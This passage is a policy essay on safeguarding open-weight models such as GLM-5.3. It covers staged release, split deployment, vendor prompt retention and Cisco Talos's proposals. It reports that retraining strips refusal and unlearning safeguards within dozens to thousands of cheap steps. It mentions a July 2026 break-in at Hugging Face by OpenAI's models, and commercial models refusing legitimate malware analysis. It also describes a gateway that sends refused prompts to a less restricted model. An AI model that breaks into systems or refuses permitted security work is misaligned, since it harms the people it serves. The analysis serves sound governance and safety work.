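A licence could require users to report faults, but a developer that can't monitor its users can't tell who has failed to do so. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Many open models are also modified several times by different people, so a downstream company may not know whose change caused a fault.

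Even an excellent fault report can improve only later versions. Most users will want a corrected classifier. But if the fault lets people misuse a main model, those who want to exploit it can keep the old copy, though honest users may update.

### Two weeks before release

A staged release lets the developer monitor a model in the ordinary way for a period before publishing its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and planned to publish the weights about two weeks after launch. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

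During those two weeks, Z.ai could collect errors and retrain the model. But Sangfor's guardrail faced 15 new threats in three months, or only about two or three every two weeks. Anything testers discover in the third week comes too late to fix the copies people have already downloaded. Anthropic published its results about a month after the weights were due, so the partners' testing evidently did not produce safeguards that could resist simple attacks.

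A longer delay can also help defenders. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That benefit lasts even if an equally capable model later becomes public, as long as people install the patches.

Developers could also hold back part of the model. In split deployment, some layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server, so the developer can stop service. Casper and colleagues point out that the two sides must communicate repeatedly as the model generates text, which slows it down, and that attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. Another option is to release an encrypted model that only works with inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

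### Safeguards inside the weights

Since nobody can make users run a classifier, some researchers try to make the model itself less useful for harm. They then test how much retraining undoes the protection. The table summarises what Casper and colleagues found. A step is one small adjustment of the model's weights.

| Method | Retraining it withstood | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse or to "unlearn" a topic | Often only dozens of steps | The knowledge is usually still there |
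| Training designed to resist tampering | Several hundred steps at best, when outside teams attacked it | Stronger versions tend to harm general knowledge and fluency |
| Removing dangerous text before training | Thousands of steps in some studies | The model can still use dangerous text that a user supplies |

Removing dangerous text from the training data works best because the model never learns the material. One team's filter for dangerous biology used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents. The resulting model knew much less about biological threats, but it could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper that contained the answer.

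Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack requiring thousands of steps might still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker would also need suitable training data, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. Results also vary between models, and a similar filter had little effect on gpt-oss.

Cybersecurity is especially hard to filter because attacking a system and defending it require much of the same knowledge. Filtering is therefore least certain to help against cyberattacks, the danger that has dominated the debate over GLM-5.3. Developers also cannot use complaints from users to correct a filter after release. If the filter removed too much biology, a hospital would have to add the missing knowledge itself or wait for the next model.

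Developers rarely publish tests of how well these protections survive retraining. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harmful uses before release.

### Do retention rules drive customers away?

Strict monitoring could reduce what vendors are able to observe. If a vendor insists on storing prompts, a bank might instead run an open model on its own machines, where the vendor would see none of the bank's prompts.

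Forlini's Fortune article *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (2026) quoted an adviser who said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. The adviser spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic. Brooke Hopkins, founder of the voice AI company Coval, said data sovereignty was "something we're talking a lot about". Rob Gregory, security chief at the advisory firm Optiv, described the choice as trading control for responsibility.

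These accounts are good evidence that the rule annoyed customers, but weaker evidence that customers left. A company can discuss open models for months without moving any work to them, since running one takes expertise and may mean giving up some of the abilities of the best closed models.

Usage figures show that open models are popular, but not why. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight. People who use models through OpenRouter send their prompts to outside servers, so a bank that left Anthropic to keep its data in-house wouldn't appear in those figures.

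The timing doesn't establish the cause either. Anthropic announced its retention rule on 9 June 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week later. That month, a US government order took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for about eighteen days. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that this order gave America's allies a reason to doubt American AI and left the US unable to watch how people used the capability. The Israeli news site CTech reported that GLM-5.2 ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter around the time the restrictions ended.

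Price is another strong reason to switch. On cyber tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on the tasks where Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists lower costs, privacy and control as reasons that organisations adopt open models.

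A fair test of the rule's effect would compare Anthropic's zero-retention customers, whose terms the rule changed, with business customers whose data Anthropic already stored. Suppose that by autumn 12% of the first group and 9% of the second had moved some work to models on their own machines. Prices and new releases would have affected both groups, so if the groups were otherwise similar, the rule would account for about 3 of the first group's 12 percentage points.

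Customers who dislike a retention rule can also switch to the vendor's other models, as Microsoft did, or to another closed vendor. Either way, a vendor still screens each request.

Even if some customers do leave, the rule could still catch more misuse overall. Let d be the share of misuse that a vendor catches by screening each request separately, and D the larger share it catches with stored prompts. If a share s of all misuse moves to models that nobody monitors, the rule still helps as long as

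(1 − s) × D > d

If d is 40% and D is 60%, the rule catches more misuse until a third of the misuse, not a third of customers, has moved. Deliberate attackers have the strongest reason to move. A thief with stolen credentials has less choice, because he can use only the models that the victim's company runs. If that company has moved to its own servers, only its own staff can notice the theft.

The vendor would lose little classifier training data from such a move, since zero-retention customers contributed almost none. But it would no longer screen each request or keep a record of flags, which could have revealed a stolen account.

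### Talos and safeguards that customers control

Cisco Talos also urges security teams to depend less on closed vendors, but because of refusals rather than data retention. A team investigating an attack has to examine malicious code, and a vendor's classifier may misclassify that work as planning an attack. Talos wants the organisation using the AI to have the final say over what the AI may do. It calls this operational sovereignty and distinguishes it from control over where data is stored.

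Talos's main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code during the investigation, so Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 instead. Talos says the switch delayed the response. The refusal was a serious false positive, but it is one case. Talos gives no figures for how often such refusals happen and advises organisations to measure their own rate.

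Talos wants the organisation to control its safeguards rather than remove them, and one of its suggestions shows why they are still necessary. A gateway would send ordinary work to a closed model and pass any refused prompt to a less restricted model that the organisation runs. In the earlier example of 100,000 prompts, the classifier flagged 609 harmless prompts and 81 harmful ones. If each flag led to a refusal, the second model could answer all 609 harmless prompts, but it would also receive the 81 harmful ones and be more likely than the closed model to answer them.

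The organisation could put its own classifier in front of the second model, with a written policy that allows malware analysis but forbids attacks on other people's systems. Its staff would then have to maintain that classifier and check it for mistakes.

A gateway also weakens the closed vendor's feedback loop. An analyst who gets an answer from the second model has little reason to complain about the first one's refusal. The vendor may still record the refusal, but without the complaint it doesn't learn that the refusal was wrong. If many customers installed gateways, complaints would fall even though the classifier had not improved. Customers could make up for the lost complaints by sending the vendor a few cleaned examples of wrongly refused prompts each month.

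Talos's most speculative idea is for an industry to pay for a shared model, governed by its members through a body like the existing centres for sharing threat information. If 50 banks used one, its operators could see attacks on all of them and maintain a classifier for banking. The members would have to agree on a safety policy, and during an attack on the whole sector they would all need the model at once. Each bank would also have to trust the shared service with prompts it had been unwilling to let Anthropic store.
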